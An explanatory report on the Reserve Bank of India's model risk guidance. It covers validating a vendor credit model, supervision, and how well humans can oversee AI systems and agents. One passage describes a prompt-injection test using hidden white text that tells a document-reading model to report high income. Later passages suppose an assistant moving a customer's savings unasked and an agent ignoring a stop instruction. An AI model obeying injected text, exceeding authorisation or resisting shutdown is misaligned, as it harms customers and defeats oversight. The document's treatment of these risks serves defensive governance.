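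The draft's general rule on customers, which bars firms from using any model that harms consumers, is even harder to apply. Every credit model rejects some people who would have repaid, and that harms them, so a literal reading would ban credit scoring. The RBI presumably means unfair or avoidable harm, but it should have said so.

Under the draft, firms should also test a model on unusual inputs, under stress and against people trying to fool it. A lender to farmers might test its credit model on data from a year of floods. If a language model reads applicants' documents, testers might add white text on a white background that instructs the model to report a high income. The draft lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the dangers for models that deal with customers. Firms should also make sure that a model does not rely on accidental patterns. If a gang of fraudsters once applied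 for loans at night, the model may have learned to flag anyone who applies at night, including nurses on the night shift.

If a model updates itself as new data arrives, the lender must define what may change automatically, justify the arrangement and monitor the model more often. Otherwise, the lender may end up using a model that differs from the one its board committee approved.

Finally, if customers interact with a model, the firm should tell them that they are dealing with AI, explain its limitations and let them switch to a human if they ask. These rights suit a chatbot. They help less with a loan-scoring model that works in the background, because the applicant never interacts with it and may not know that it exists. Human assistance is also not the same as a human review of the decision, since the employee on the phone may be able to do no more than read out the refusal. (The draft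 separately expects staff to be able to override an AI model or switch it off.)

### A lender buys a scoring model

To illustrate the requirements, suppose a non-bank lender that makes small loans to shopkeepers wants to buy a machine-learning model from a vendor. The model reads an applicant's bank statements and tax filings and estimates the chance of default. The figures in this example are invented.

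The lender first writes down why it wants the model and what it will use it for, such as loans of up to ₹200,000 to shopkeepers in three states. If the sales team starts using the score for farmers a year later, someone can point to this record and object. The RBI also expects the lender to weigh the model's benefits against its costs and risks, including unfairness.

The lender then does due diligence on the vendor's reputation, the soundness and limitations of its method, and the data behind the model. It finds that the vendor trained the model on 400,000 loans, most of them to salaried people in large cities. The lender can still consider the model, but now knows that it must test how well the model works for shopkeepers.

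A lender's contract with its model provider must give the lender enough technical documentation to validate the model, according to the *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Data Security Council of India, an industry body for data protection. The contract must also let both the lender and the RBI audit the model, and set out how the service would continue or end if the two companies stopped working together. The draft guidance warns that a model's behaviour can change when its provider updates it, so the lender would be wise to add a clause requiring notice before any update.

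The lender then enters the model in its inventory, listing the head of shopkeeper lending as the owner and the vendor as the developer. The entry also records that the score depends on another company's software, which turns bank statements into tables, and that the lender's pricing spreadsheet depends on the score. The model goes into the high tier because it will decide most of the lender's applications with little human involvement.

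#### The lender's own tests

The vendor supplies a certificate from a testing firm, which reports an AUC of 78%. The lender cannot rely on it, because the RBI requires the lender to validate the model independently, whatever assurance the vendor provides. The requirement is sensible because the certificate shows how well the model ranks the vendor's borrowers, and the lender's borrowers are different.

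The validators take 20,000 of the lender's old loans, give the model only the information that was available when each borrower applied, and compare its estimates with what happened. The AUC is 71%, which is worse than advertised but still useful, so they next check whether the estimated percentages are right, which the AUC does not measure. Of 2,000 borrowers whose risk the model estimated at about 8%, 240 (12%) defaulted.

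This difference determines whether the lender makes money. If the lender earns ₹5,000 on a repaid loan and loses ₹45,000 on a default, as before, it breaks even at a default risk of 10%. On average, it makes ₹1,000 on a loan with an 8% risk and loses ₹1,000 on one with a 12% risk. The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the model by multiplying each estimate by 1.5.

The fairness assessment shows why this would be a mistake. The old loans include 1,000 to women, for whom the model predicted an average risk of 9%. Only 60 of them, or 6%, defaulted. To judge whether this could be chance, the validators calculate the standard error of the default rate, where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of loans:

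√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.75 percentage points

The true rate is therefore very probably between 4.5% and 7.5% (two standard errors either side of 6%), so the model overestimates the risk of lending to women. Multiplying all estimates by 1.5 would raise their average from 9% to 13.5%, which is above the break-even point. The lender would then reject the typical woman in the group even though lending to her would be profitable.

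A smaller lender might have missed this. With only 100 loans to women and the same default rate, the standard error would be about 2.4 points and the range would be roughly 1% to 11%, which includes the model's 9%. The lender could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of bias, even though it had too little data to find any.

The validators trace this to the weight the model gives to business assets, because many of these families have registered the shop in the husband's name. The lender could correct the estimates separately for men and women, but it would then treat two applicants with identical finances differently because of their sex. It instead asks the vendor to remove or replace the input, then tests the model again.

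#### Approval and launch

The validation report goes to the board's risk management committee, which must approve any high-risk model. The vendor needs four months to change the model. The committee could wait, or it could approve the old version as an exception, set a deadline for the repair and monitor the model more closely. For example, it could let the model approve both men and women but send any woman's application the model would reject to a loan officer. The committee must record its reasons, which should discourage members from approving a model just to get a vendor's discount before it expires.

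Before launch, the lender checks that the model gives the same results in its live systems as it did in the tests. Technicians run 1,000 saved applications through both the test and live systems and compare the scores. This catches expensive mistakes, such as one system recording income in rupees and the other in thousands of rupees.

The lender also needs a fallback in case the model becomes unavailable. It keeps its old scorecard and rehearses a day of lending with it.

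#### Monitoring and the yearly review

Once the model is in use, the lender has to watch for "data drift", where the applicants change, and "concept drift", where the applicants look the same but the connection between their finances and their repayments changes. Concept drift might happen, for example, when a new online retailer starts taking business from small shops.

Data drift is quicker to detect, because the lender need not wait to see who defaults. The RBI does not prescribe a measure, but many lenders use the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands by risk score and compare each band's share at launch, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

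PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose 20% of applicants were in the low-risk band at launch, 50% in the middle and 30% in the high-risk band, and that the shares are now 10%, 45% and 45%. The index is about 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means the lender should act. This value is in between, so the lender should investigate. It may have started attracting weaker shops, or the bank-statement software may be misreading a new format. The index can't detect concept drift. To find that, the lender has to compare predicted with actual defaults as the loans age.

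In the eighth month, the vendor announces a new version. The lender must assess its effects before installing it, and must validate and approve the model again if the change is material by the lender's own definition. It runs 10,000 saved applications through both versions. The new version rejects 200 people whom the old one approved and approves 200 whom the old one rejected, so 4% of decisions change. Comparing only approval rates would miss this, because each version approves 6,500 applications. If the lender has defined a material change as one that alters more than 2% of decisions, it must validate and approve the model again.

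The lender reviews the model's tier at least once a year, because the model may have become more important since launch, for example if the lender now uses it for larger loans. When the lender retires the model, it must tell everyone who relies on the score, including the people who maintain the pricing spreadsheet.

In July 2026, the RBI published separate draft rules on data governance, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). Regulated entities would need a board-level data committee and a "single source of truth" for each item of data. A single source would help with monitoring, since a lender cannot tell whether its applicants' incomes have changed if two departments record income differently.

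### If the vendor will not disclose enough

Vendors often have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and the RBI's draft addresses this in two sets of provisions that are not fully consistent. The provisions on third-party models would require the lender to obtain enough documentation to validate the model. The provisions on AI allow for cases where a provider does not disclose enough, and would require the lender to identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by limiting its use of the model.

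The best way to reconcile them is to ask whether the lender can still validate the model for its planned use. A lender can learn a good deal without seeing inside the model. It can run its own old loans through the model, as in the example, and compare the results with those of a simple scorecard. It can also change one input at a time, such as raising an applicant's income by ₹5,000, to see how the score changes.

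A lender can't learn everything about a vendor's model by testing it on its own loans. If the vendor won't say which loans it used for training, the lender can't rule out that they included its test loans, which the vendor might have bought from a credit bureau, for example. The model would then do well in the test partly because it had been trained on the answers. The lender also can't find out how the model treats kinds of applicants that are missing from the lender's records.

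The shopkeepers' lender might therefore use a secretive vendor's score only for loans below ₹25,000, or only as a second opinion alongside its own scorecard. If the vendor wouldn't even let the lender test the score on old loans, the lender could not validate it. The draft allows AI only where the firm can manage the risk, so the lender would have to find another vendor or do without.

This is harder for lenders with little bargaining power. A large bank can demand documents from a small scoring company, but a small lender is unlikely to get them from one of the world's biggest AI developers, whose general-purpose models it may use to read applicants' paperwork. Limiting how it uses such a model is probably the only protection the lender can arrange by itself. Several small lenders could negotiate together and share the cost of technical tests, but each would still need to try the model on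 its own borrowers. Each would also need a validator who had no part in building, owning or using the model, and a firm with two data analysts may not have one. The draft doesn't make clear whether a lender could hire an outside consultant as the validator.

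## How binding are these principles, and which firms fall outside them?

A lender that ignored the model risk guidance would not automatically break a rule. The RBI makes binding rules mainly through directions, which it issues under laws such as the Banking Regulation Act of 1949, and it can fine a bank that disobeys one. Its guidance sets out what it regards as sound practice and leaves firms more room to do things their own way.

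The June draft is guidance in this sense. The RBI wrote "should" throughout, said the draft was meant to assist firms, and added that its directions prevail over the draft wherever the two conflict. The RBI had first planned something firmer. Its 2024 draft on credit models used "shall". According to The Statesman's *RBI asks fintech firms, digital payment cos to ensure responsible innovation*, those rules would have taken effect within three months, and lenders would have had six months to validate their existing models.

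In the second draft, the RBI extended its principles to every model a lender uses but made them less strict. It does not appear to have explained why. It may have done so because the principles now cover both a national bank's credit model and a rural co-operative's chatbot, and a deadline that is reasonable for the bank could be impossible for the co-operative.

The June draft has no start date and no penalties. EconoTimes mentions neither in its account of the December text, though the article is short and there may be a transition period. The RBI has set a start date for other rules. In July it amended its directions on the work of bank boards, effective 1 October (Jain, 2026, *RBI directs bank boards to sharpen strategic focus, effective Oct 2026*).

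Public consultation does not make a document binding. The *Framework for Formulation of Regulations* covers consultation and impact analysis for regulations the RBI makes under its statutory powers, but the RBI also asked for comments on the model risk guidance.

### How supervisors could still enforce it

Suppose an RBI inspector finds that a bank never validated the scoring model it bought. The RBI probably could not fine the bank just for departing from guidance. But the inspector can conclude that the bank manages its risks badly, and the RBI can then issue that bank a binding order to stop using the model until it has validated it.

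The RBI has done something similar with IT systems. In April 2024 it barred Kotak Mahindra Bank from signing up customers online and issuing new credit cards, after inspections in two successive years found serious weaknesses in the bank's IT risk management. The restrictions lasted almost ten months and probably hurt the bank more than a fine would have. But Kotak had fallen short of existing IT rules, so the case is a better precedent for a lender whose model failure breaks some other rule than for one that breaches only these principles.

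Many model failures would fall under the RBI's binding directions on outsourcing IT and on digital lending. In August 2026, the RBI told non-bank lenders to comply with the digital lending rules and to identify risks from technology-driven business models early, according to Sen (2026), in *RBI seeks NBFC feedback on revolving credit rules*. In November, Deputy Governor Murmu also asked bank directors to be alert to AI governance, cybersecurity and the mis-selling of products, according to Amar Ujala's *तकनीक और जोखिम पर ध्यान दीजिए* (2026). Directors are unlikely to treat the guidance as optional after hearing this from a deputy governor.

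Enforcement of this kind depends on an inspector noticing the problem. The RBI supervises thousands of non-bank lenders and co-operative banks and can't closely examine each one's models every year. A large bank under constant supervision will probably treat the guidance almost like law, while a small lender might ignore it for years.

### The firms it covers

The RBI applied the June draft to eleven kinds of regulated entity, and the list did not change in December:

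| Kind of firm | What it does |
|---|---|
| Commercial banks, including foreign banks | Offer the full range of banking |
| Small finance banks | Lend mostly to small borrowers |
| Payments banks | Take small deposits and make payments, but cannot lend |
| Local area banks | Operate in a few neighbouring districts |
| Regional rural banks | Lend mainly in the countryside |
| Urban co-operative banks | Belong to their members, mostly in towns |
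| Rural co-operative banks | Finance farm credit at state and district level |
| All-India financial institutions | Fund exports, farming, housing, infrastructure and small firms |
| Non-bank lenders and other non-bank financial companies | Lend or provide related services without a banking licence |
| Asset reconstruction companies | Buy bad loans |
| Credit information companies | Collect repayment records and sell scores |

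The list of covered firms is long, and no firm is exempt because it is small. The RBI sorts non-bank financial companies into four layers, mainly by size and risk, and all four are covered. The lowest layer includes some companies that do not lend, such as account aggregators, which pass a customer's bank data to a lender with the customer's consent.

The draft defines rural co-operative banks as state and district co-operative banks, which leaves out the roughly 100,000 village credit societies that deal directly with farmers. Few of these societies are likely to use AI today. If a district bank gave them a scoring tool, the guidance would apply to the bank, but perhaps not to a society that used the score badly.

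Payment companies are a more important omission. The executives who promoted AI at the August festival came from Axis Bank, Mastercard, Paytm and Google, and only Axis Bank is clearly on the list. The RBI does regulate non-bank payment operators in other ways. In November 2026 it issued a single cybersecurity rulebook for them, which includes annual system audits and also deals with the outside companies that connect cash machines (Kawale, 2026, *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities*). The rulebook should make a payment company's fraud model harder to hack, but it is less likely to reveal that a model working as designed keeps blocking honest customers.

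### Fintech firms without a licence

Nageswaran was addressing fintech firms, many of which the RBI does not regulate directly. FinBox's *The Pattern #209*, a newsletter from a company that sells lending software, describes Indian digital lending as running on outsourced models, including fintech firms' scorecards and vendors' underwriting software. Lenders used to assume they could blame the model's provider when a group of loans went bad. The draft does not allow this, as Outlook Business' *Why RBI Wants Banks to Put Tighter Checks on AI Use* also reports.

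Under the guidance, the RBI can't fine a fintech firm and can influence it only through the firm's contract with a lender. That gives the RBI little power over a popular app that supplies a small non-bank lender with most of its customers, because the lender depends on the app too much to end the contract.

The contract may also not cover a model that acts before the lender sees an application. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan through an app, whose model drops 400 of them and sends 600 to the lender. The lender could test its credit model carefully for bias and find that it treats men and women equally, even though the app dropped women twice as often as men. The lender would have no record of the 400. The draft applies to third-party models that a lender relies on "at any stage of the model lifecycle", but the app's operator could argue that the filter is part of its marketing and that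 the lender does not use it. The RBI could close this gap by asking lenders to obtain figures on the people their partners turn away. As the guidance stands, this is the easiest way for AI to become the "filter for exclusion" that Nageswaran warned about without any regulated firm having a biased model.

### AI developers abroad

The RBI has even less authority over the companies whose agents prompted his warning. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google do not need an RBI licence to develop a model in the United States, even if every bank in India uses it. The RBI can ask a bank to consider the danger of depending on a few providers and to limit its use of any model it does not understand. It cannot require the developer to test the model before release, report an incident or keep an old version running until Indian banks have checked the new one.

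Guidance on how Indian banks manage their own models does not restrain foreign model developers. This matters little for most uses in lending, because the bank decides what the model does and can check the results. It matters more for the incidents of 2026, because an intruder using a foreign model does not need a contract with an Indian bank.

### Markets and insurance

SEBI's requirements are less detailed than the RBI's, but some are binding. In February 2025 it amended its regulations to make the firms it registers solely responsible for their use of AI. A broker, for example, is responsible for the security of investors' data and for the system's output, whether it built the system or bought it. The rule contains no instructions for testing these systems. SEBI's June 2025 proposals, still pending in August 2026, would add expectations on testing, fairness and oversight by senior managers.

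The IRDAI's study group was formed only in June 2026, and AI-specific rules for insurers do not seem to have followed yet. An insurer that uses AI to set a premium or reject a claim must still follow the general rules on cybersecurity and treating customers fairly, but it has no equivalent of the RBI's guidance on validating models. A bank could therefore validate the model that decides a customer's loan, while the insurer whose policy it sells with that loan follows no comparable standard for its pricing model.

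### National guidelines and data protection

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, place no new legal duty on lenders. They cover the whole economy and adopt the seven "sutras" that the RBI's FREE-AI committee developed for finance. The government decided against a general AI law for now, and the guidelines rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and industry regulators.

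Their most useful addition for finance is a proposed national database of AI incidents, which could help banks learn from each other's failures. Reporting would be mostly voluntary, though, and a bank has reasons not to report a model that wrongly rejected thousands of people.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is binding, with fines of up to ₹2.5 billion for the worst failures. It gives people no general right to refuse an automated decision, have a human review it or receive an explanation. But it requires firms to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to use it for a decision that affects the person. Firms the government designates as "significant", which could include large banks, must also check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

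Suppose a bank refuses a shopkeeper a loan because its records show half her real income. Under the Act, she can ask what personal data the bank holds and have the income figure corrected. If the data is right but the model misjudges irregular deposits, the Act gives her little help. The RBI's older fair-practice rules, under which banks should give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing, help a little more. But a bank could comply by writing "insufficient credit score", which does not tell her what to change.

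Most of the Act's duties also don't take effect until May 2027, under rules the government notified in November 2025. Sen reports that the RBI is already urging lenders to comply, which makes sense because a lender may need a year or more to locate all its customer data.

### The data governance draft

The RBI's July 2026 draft on data governance would fill part of the gap between the data protection law and the model guidance. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026) reports that the draft would divide responsibility for data among three roles. Usually, the owner answers for a set of data, the steward looks after its quality, and the custodian runs the systems that store it. If the shopkeeper's income were wrong in three databases, someone would then be responsible for correcting all three.

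The draft also covers data-sharing with third parties, according to *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs*, so it would affect what a lender may send to a fintech partner. Comments closed on 17 August. The RBI does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so lenders had final principles for their models while the rules for the data used in them were still in draft.

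### Objections to the draft

Much of the public criticism came from consultants, industry bodies and newsletters, and some of these sell compliance services. Their complaints are still worth taking seriously because they mostly concern what a lender would have to do on its first day.

The most common complaint is that the RBI did not define success. All About Fintech's *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidance* points out that the draft contains no numerical limit for bias, no testing method and no standard for training data, so every firm has to invent its own way to test fairness. DSCI, the data protection industry body, listed explainability thresholds and their technical feasibility among the points open to comment.

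A single limit for every lender would be too crude, but the RBI could have named two or three acceptable tests and asked lenders to report the results in the same form, so that it could at least compare them. As it is, a lender may choose its test after seeing which one it passes.

Small lenders have a strong case that the cost is heavier for them. *Model built or bought, the risk is still yours* (2026), from the consultancy Uniqus, forecasts the steepest increase in work for non-bank lenders, small finance banks and digital lenders. Suppose an independent validator costs ₹2.5 million a year. A lender with ₹500 million in loans that hires one would spend 0.5% of its loan book on validation, while a bank with ₹500 billion in loans that hires 20 would spend 0.01%. The salaries are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic, and this difference gives small lenders a reason to go without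 models or to merge.

The RBI's draft says a firm's arrangements should match its size and complexity, which ought to help small firms. However, its call for independent validation makes no exception for them. It could at least have said whether technical tests that several lenders pay for together would count.

All About Fintech notes that banks will gain much more insight into vendors' models, which could be a business risk for the vendors. A scoring company whose main asset is its method may reasonably fear that a large bank will read the documentation and build its own version. Confidentiality agreements can reduce this risk, as can the draft's provision for audits by outside experts, who can examine the method without passing it on to the bank.

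DSCI also brought up the timeline and the overlap with the RBI's rules on IT risk, outsourcing and cybersecurity. A single purchased model can fall under all of these rules, and a lender may assess the same vendor three times for three departments.

The December text did not exempt small firms as a class. EconoTimes does not mention numerical thresholds, other relief for small lenders, a new way to deal with vendors that refuse to disclose, or a published response to the comments. The RBI may have made changes too detailed for a short news story, but lenders would be unwise to assume that it did.

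### Singapore and the European Union

*The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles*, by the risk-technology analysis firm Chartis, finds the draft broadly in line with the approach of US and European regulators, with more explicit controls on AI. This fairly describes what the RBI asks for, but the draft's legal force is much closer to that of Singapore's approach than Europe's.

| | India | Singapore | European Union |
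|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance, backed by general supervisory powers | Proposed guidelines, backed by general supervisory powers | Law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches |
| Credit scoring | Each lender assigns a risk tier | Each firm assesses how much is at stake | High-risk by law when it concerns individuals; duties start on 2 December 2027 |
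| Duties on model providers | None directly | None directly | Yes, for general-purpose models since August 2025 |

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Like the RBI, it wants firms to judge a system by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The proposal includes a 12-month transition, the kind of detail Indian lenders asked for. Singapore has also done more to help with fairness. In 2021 a group of banks and technology firms convened by the authority published a method for testing credit scoring, with worked examples. The method is voluntary, but it gives lenders a starting point.

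The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, regardless of the lender's own view. All About Fintech highlights the Act's requirements to reduce risks to fundamental rights, examine the training data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act sets no numerical limit for bias either and leaves the detail to technical standards, so the newsletter's claim that the EU puts the test into law is too strong. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, partly because those standards were delayed.

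Europe's written rules are therefore stricter than India's, but an Indian lender may be checking its credit model under the RBI's guidance a year before a European lender must do so under the AI Act. India's coverage is also wider in one respect, since the European category excludes fraud-detection systems and loans to companies.

Data protection law already gives European borrowers some protection. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The bureau itself is therefore subject to strict limits on such decisions, and the person scored may be able to demand human review. Indian law gives borrowers no similar right.

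The largest difference concerns model providers. Developers of general-purpose models in the EU must document them and give technical information to companies that build products on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Indian lenders may benefit indirectly, because a developer that has already written the documents for its European customers has less reason to refuse them to others, though Indian lenders would still have to negotiate for them.

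## Can human oversight restrain AI systems that act on their own?

Nageswaran asked for humans in the loop but did not say what those humans should be able to do. Malhotra, the RBI governor, took the same position four days later, according to Business Today's *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI* (2026). How well oversight works depends largely on whether people have time to act before the harm is done and how good they are at spotting a machine's mistakes.

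### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can oversee an AI system before, during or after its decisions. Before a decision takes effect, a loan officer can approve or reject what the system proposes. Specialists often reserve the term "human in the loop" for this. While the system runs, a supervisor can watch its decisions and step in when something looks wrong. Specialists call this "human on the loop". Afterwards, a reviewer can check the decisions and correct the bad ones.

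Having a person approve each decision gives the most control, but the system can then work no faster than that person. Monitoring the system as it runs takes less staff time because one supervisor can cover thousands of decisions, though it helps only if the problem is visible and there is still time to stop it. Reviewing decisions afterward cannot prevent the first mistake, but it is the best way to find patterns. For example, if a model keeps rejecting shopkeepers in one district, each refusal may look reasonable until someone reads 50 of them together.

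When a person should review an AI system's decision depends mostly on whether the bank can reverse the result. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan on Monday, it can still offer the loan on Friday, and most applicants will have lost little. But if it sends an instant payment to a thief, the money may be gone within minutes. Reviewing decisions afterwards is therefore adequate for many small loans but a poor safeguard for payments.

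### The RBI's provisions on oversight

Four paragraphs of the RBI's June draft cover human oversight. The RBI asks lenders to oversee their AI models robustly, including those that make decisions automatically. Lenders can choose whether people approve the models' decisions or monitor them. The RBI also asks that people periodically review the models' output and decisions for anomalies.

Lenders should also be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, "including kill-switch arrangements". Overriding a model means changing one of its decisions, for example by approving an applicant it rejected. Suspending it stops it temporarily, perhaps so that engineers can investigate a jump in refusals. A kill switch lets staff deactivate it immediately.

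The remaining provisions concern the human overseers, who should understand the model well enough to challenge it. Lenders should also take account of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and decision fatigue, the decline in people's judgement after making many decisions in a row.

Finally, the RBI wants lenders to review how well their oversight works, including overrides, incidents and near misses. A near miss might be a clerk noticing, by luck, that a model is about to raise 3,000 credit limits tenfold because of a misplaced decimal point. Nobody loses money, so the bank may not record it, but a similar error could go unnoticed next time. If reviewers have accepted all of the last 5,000 decisions, either the model is extremely accurate or the reviewers are no longer checking its decisions properly.

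The December guidance keeps the substance of this. According to EconoTimes, people should be able to "intervene, override, suspend or deactivate" AI systems, and the guidance still lists automation bias, excessive reliance and decision fatigue. The article does not use the words "kill switch", so it is unclear whether the guidance kept that phrase. It does not mention trained reviewers or near misses either.

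In June, ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026) reported that the RBI wanted a kill switch in every AI system so that a person could shut down a faulty model at once. The RBI's draft is looser, asking for "appropriate" measures without saying how quickly a model must stop or who may stop it. Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who founded the Indian Governance and Policy Project, told ThePrint that the RBI had left too many details to individual firms, and he wanted it to put lending models in the high-risk tier everywhere. His criticism applies to the oversight provisions, since one bank could have a loan officer check every refusal while another has an analyst glance at a monthly chart, and both could report that they had human oversight.

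A kill switch is also of little use if the bank cannot operate without the model. If switching off a fraud model means either letting every payment through unchecked or stopping them all, an employee will hesitate to do it unless the bank has rehearsed a fallback.

Switching off an agent is harder still, because it may be halfway through a task. It may have cancelled a borrower's old repayment schedule but not yet set up the new one. The switch should also cut the agent's access to the payment system from outside, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it, and no bank should assume it will after the incidents of 2026.

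### Ten minutes a case

A hypothetical bank makes 50,000 automated decisions a day on loans, credit limits and suspicious payments. Its software flags the least certain 1%, or 500 decisions, for a person to check. If each check takes ten minutes and a reviewer has six productive hours a day, the bank needs 14 reviewers. It would need nearly 1,400 if a person had to approve every decision.

A bank with only five reviewers would probably let the time per case fall to under five minutes rather than let cases pile up. That would be easier, and the bank could still report that a human had reviewed every flagged decision.

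Reviewers can also correct only the mistakes that are flagged. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 decisions are wrong and 150 of these are flagged. If reviewers catch 60% of the flagged mistakes, they correct 90, and 410 remain. Even if they caught all 150, 350 would remain, because cases in which the model was wrong but confident are not flagged. Good borrowers whom the model misjudges may well be in this group.

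The bank could also review 100 randomly chosen unflagged decisions a day. This would take another 1,000 minutes a day, or about two more people. Over 20 working days, they would find about 14 mistakes if they recognised them all. Correcting those would help few customers directly, but 14 may be enough to reveal that the mistakes have something in common.

The 50,000 decisions could instead be payments by AI agents, which the payment system completes within seconds. The bank can hold the 500 flagged payments until someone has reviewed them, but they will not arrive evenly through the day. If 100 arrive in one hour, ten reviewers can check 60 in that hour, and the last of the remaining 40 will wait about 40 minutes more. Customers at a shop counter will not wait that long. If the bank lets the payments through and checks them later, its reviewers will often be tracing money that has already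 left the account.

A faulty agent can also do a lot of damage in the ten minutes a reviewer takes to check one payment. If it sends ₹2,000 to the wrong account every two seconds, it will make 300 payments in that time, worth ₹600,000. A daily limit of ₹20,000 would stop it after ten payments, or about 20 seconds. A person would have set that limit days earlier, and software would enforce it. With fast agents, people exercise most of their useful control before the agent starts.

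### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The 60% in the example may be optimistic. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Expertise helped a great deal, as the RBI assumes in asking for trained reviewers, but the most experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions.

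In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay, with and without a model's estimate of the risk. The estimate made the predictions more accurate. But the participants could not judge how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the model less when it performed worse. None of this changed when the researchers presented the estimate in different ways. Loan officers might do better, since they know the work and are accountable for the results.

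Adding a person can make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI. A bank should therefore not expect a reviewer to improve a good credit model's everyday decisions. The better reason to have a reviewer is to catch unusual failures, such as a misread bank statement, where the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

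People are especially bad at finding things that rarely occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a loan file is a different task, but the problem is probably similar. In the invented bank, 30% of the flagged decisions are wrong but only 0.7% of the others are, so a reviewer checking the random sample will see almost only correct decisions and may stop reading closely.

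Some evidence also suggests that fatigue affects lending decisions. In *Quantifying the Cost of Decision Fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 loan applications decided by credit officers at a large bank. Approvals fell around midday and then recovered. They estimated that keeping to the early-morning approval rate would have brought the bank about $509,000 more in one month. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because the applications handled at midday may have differed from the others.

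Some ways of presenting an AI system's advice do seem to help people avoid following its mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's advice. Those who had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received it with an explanation. They also disliked these arrangements, and the most effective were the least popular, so a bank that lets its reviewers design their own software will probably get a less effective design. The result is a problem for the RBI's emphasis on explainability, since an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

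Accountability helps too. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a flight simulation made fewer such mistakes when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or accuracy.

A bank could also test how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. The hypothetical bank could add 20 cases with known mistakes to the 500 its reviewers see each day. If they catch 12, the catch rate is about 60%, and the test takes only 200 minutes of reviewers' time. Reviewers would also see mistakes more often, which should keep them alert. The RBI does not ask for such a test, but it would measure oversight better than the number of cases reviewed does.

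### Does the guidance fit agents?

One objection to the RBI's draft is that it assumes one model making one decision. A validator can compare a credit score with whether the borrower later repaid. But an agent may take 20 steps and use several models, and validating each part does not show that the agent will complete the whole task correctly. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

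The objection is only partly right, because the draft does not mention agents by name but defines a model broadly enough to include them. The RBI also tells lenders to consider "the level of autonomy" when they set an AI model's risk tier, so an agent that can move money by itself should be in a higher tier than the same software used only to write letters.

But a high tier adds no requirements specific to agents. The draft does not require the lender to list the tools an agent may use, cap what it can spend, or decide which steps need a person's approval. The validator has no method for testing a sequence of actions. Even with careful documentation, a board committee could approve an agent with far wider access to the bank's accounts than its job requires.

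The RBI's cybersecurity advisory fills part of this gap for banks by treating AI agents as privileged users with minimal access and approval gates. The two documents make more sense together, and the RBI would do well to combine them if it issues further requirements for AI.

Monitoring AI agents may also become less effective. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

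### What did the customer authorise?

Four days after issuing its guidance, the RBI published a speech in which Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. partly conceded the objection. He said that agents require banks to think beyond conventional model governance, according to an IANS report carried by Prokerala, *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026).

His example begins with a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse her monthly spending. Most people would say this does not authorise the assistant to buy something or move money. But to do the analysis, the assistant may need to log in to her account, and a login that lets it read the statement may also let it make a payment. If the assistant finds that she could earn more interest elsewhere and moves her savings without being asked, it may be pursuing what it takes to be her goal.

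Swaminathan then asked how a bank's monitoring system can distinguish a payment the customer authorised from one that an agent made with her genuine credentials. This is difficult because fraud systems look for signs that someone else is using the account, such as a new phone, an unfamiliar city or several wrong passwords. An agent running on the customer's own phone with her password shows none of these signs, so its login and payment look normal to the bank.

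He wants banks to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and give customers a way to monitor, restrict or withdraw the permission. The simplest way to do this is for the bank to give each agent its own digital key, valid only for certain actions, so that it doesn't use the customer's password. The key for the spending analysis would let the agent read the account but not make payments. If the assistant tried to move her savings, the bank would see which agent had made the request and refuse it. This works only if customers don't hand over their passwords anyway, and many will if that is quicker.

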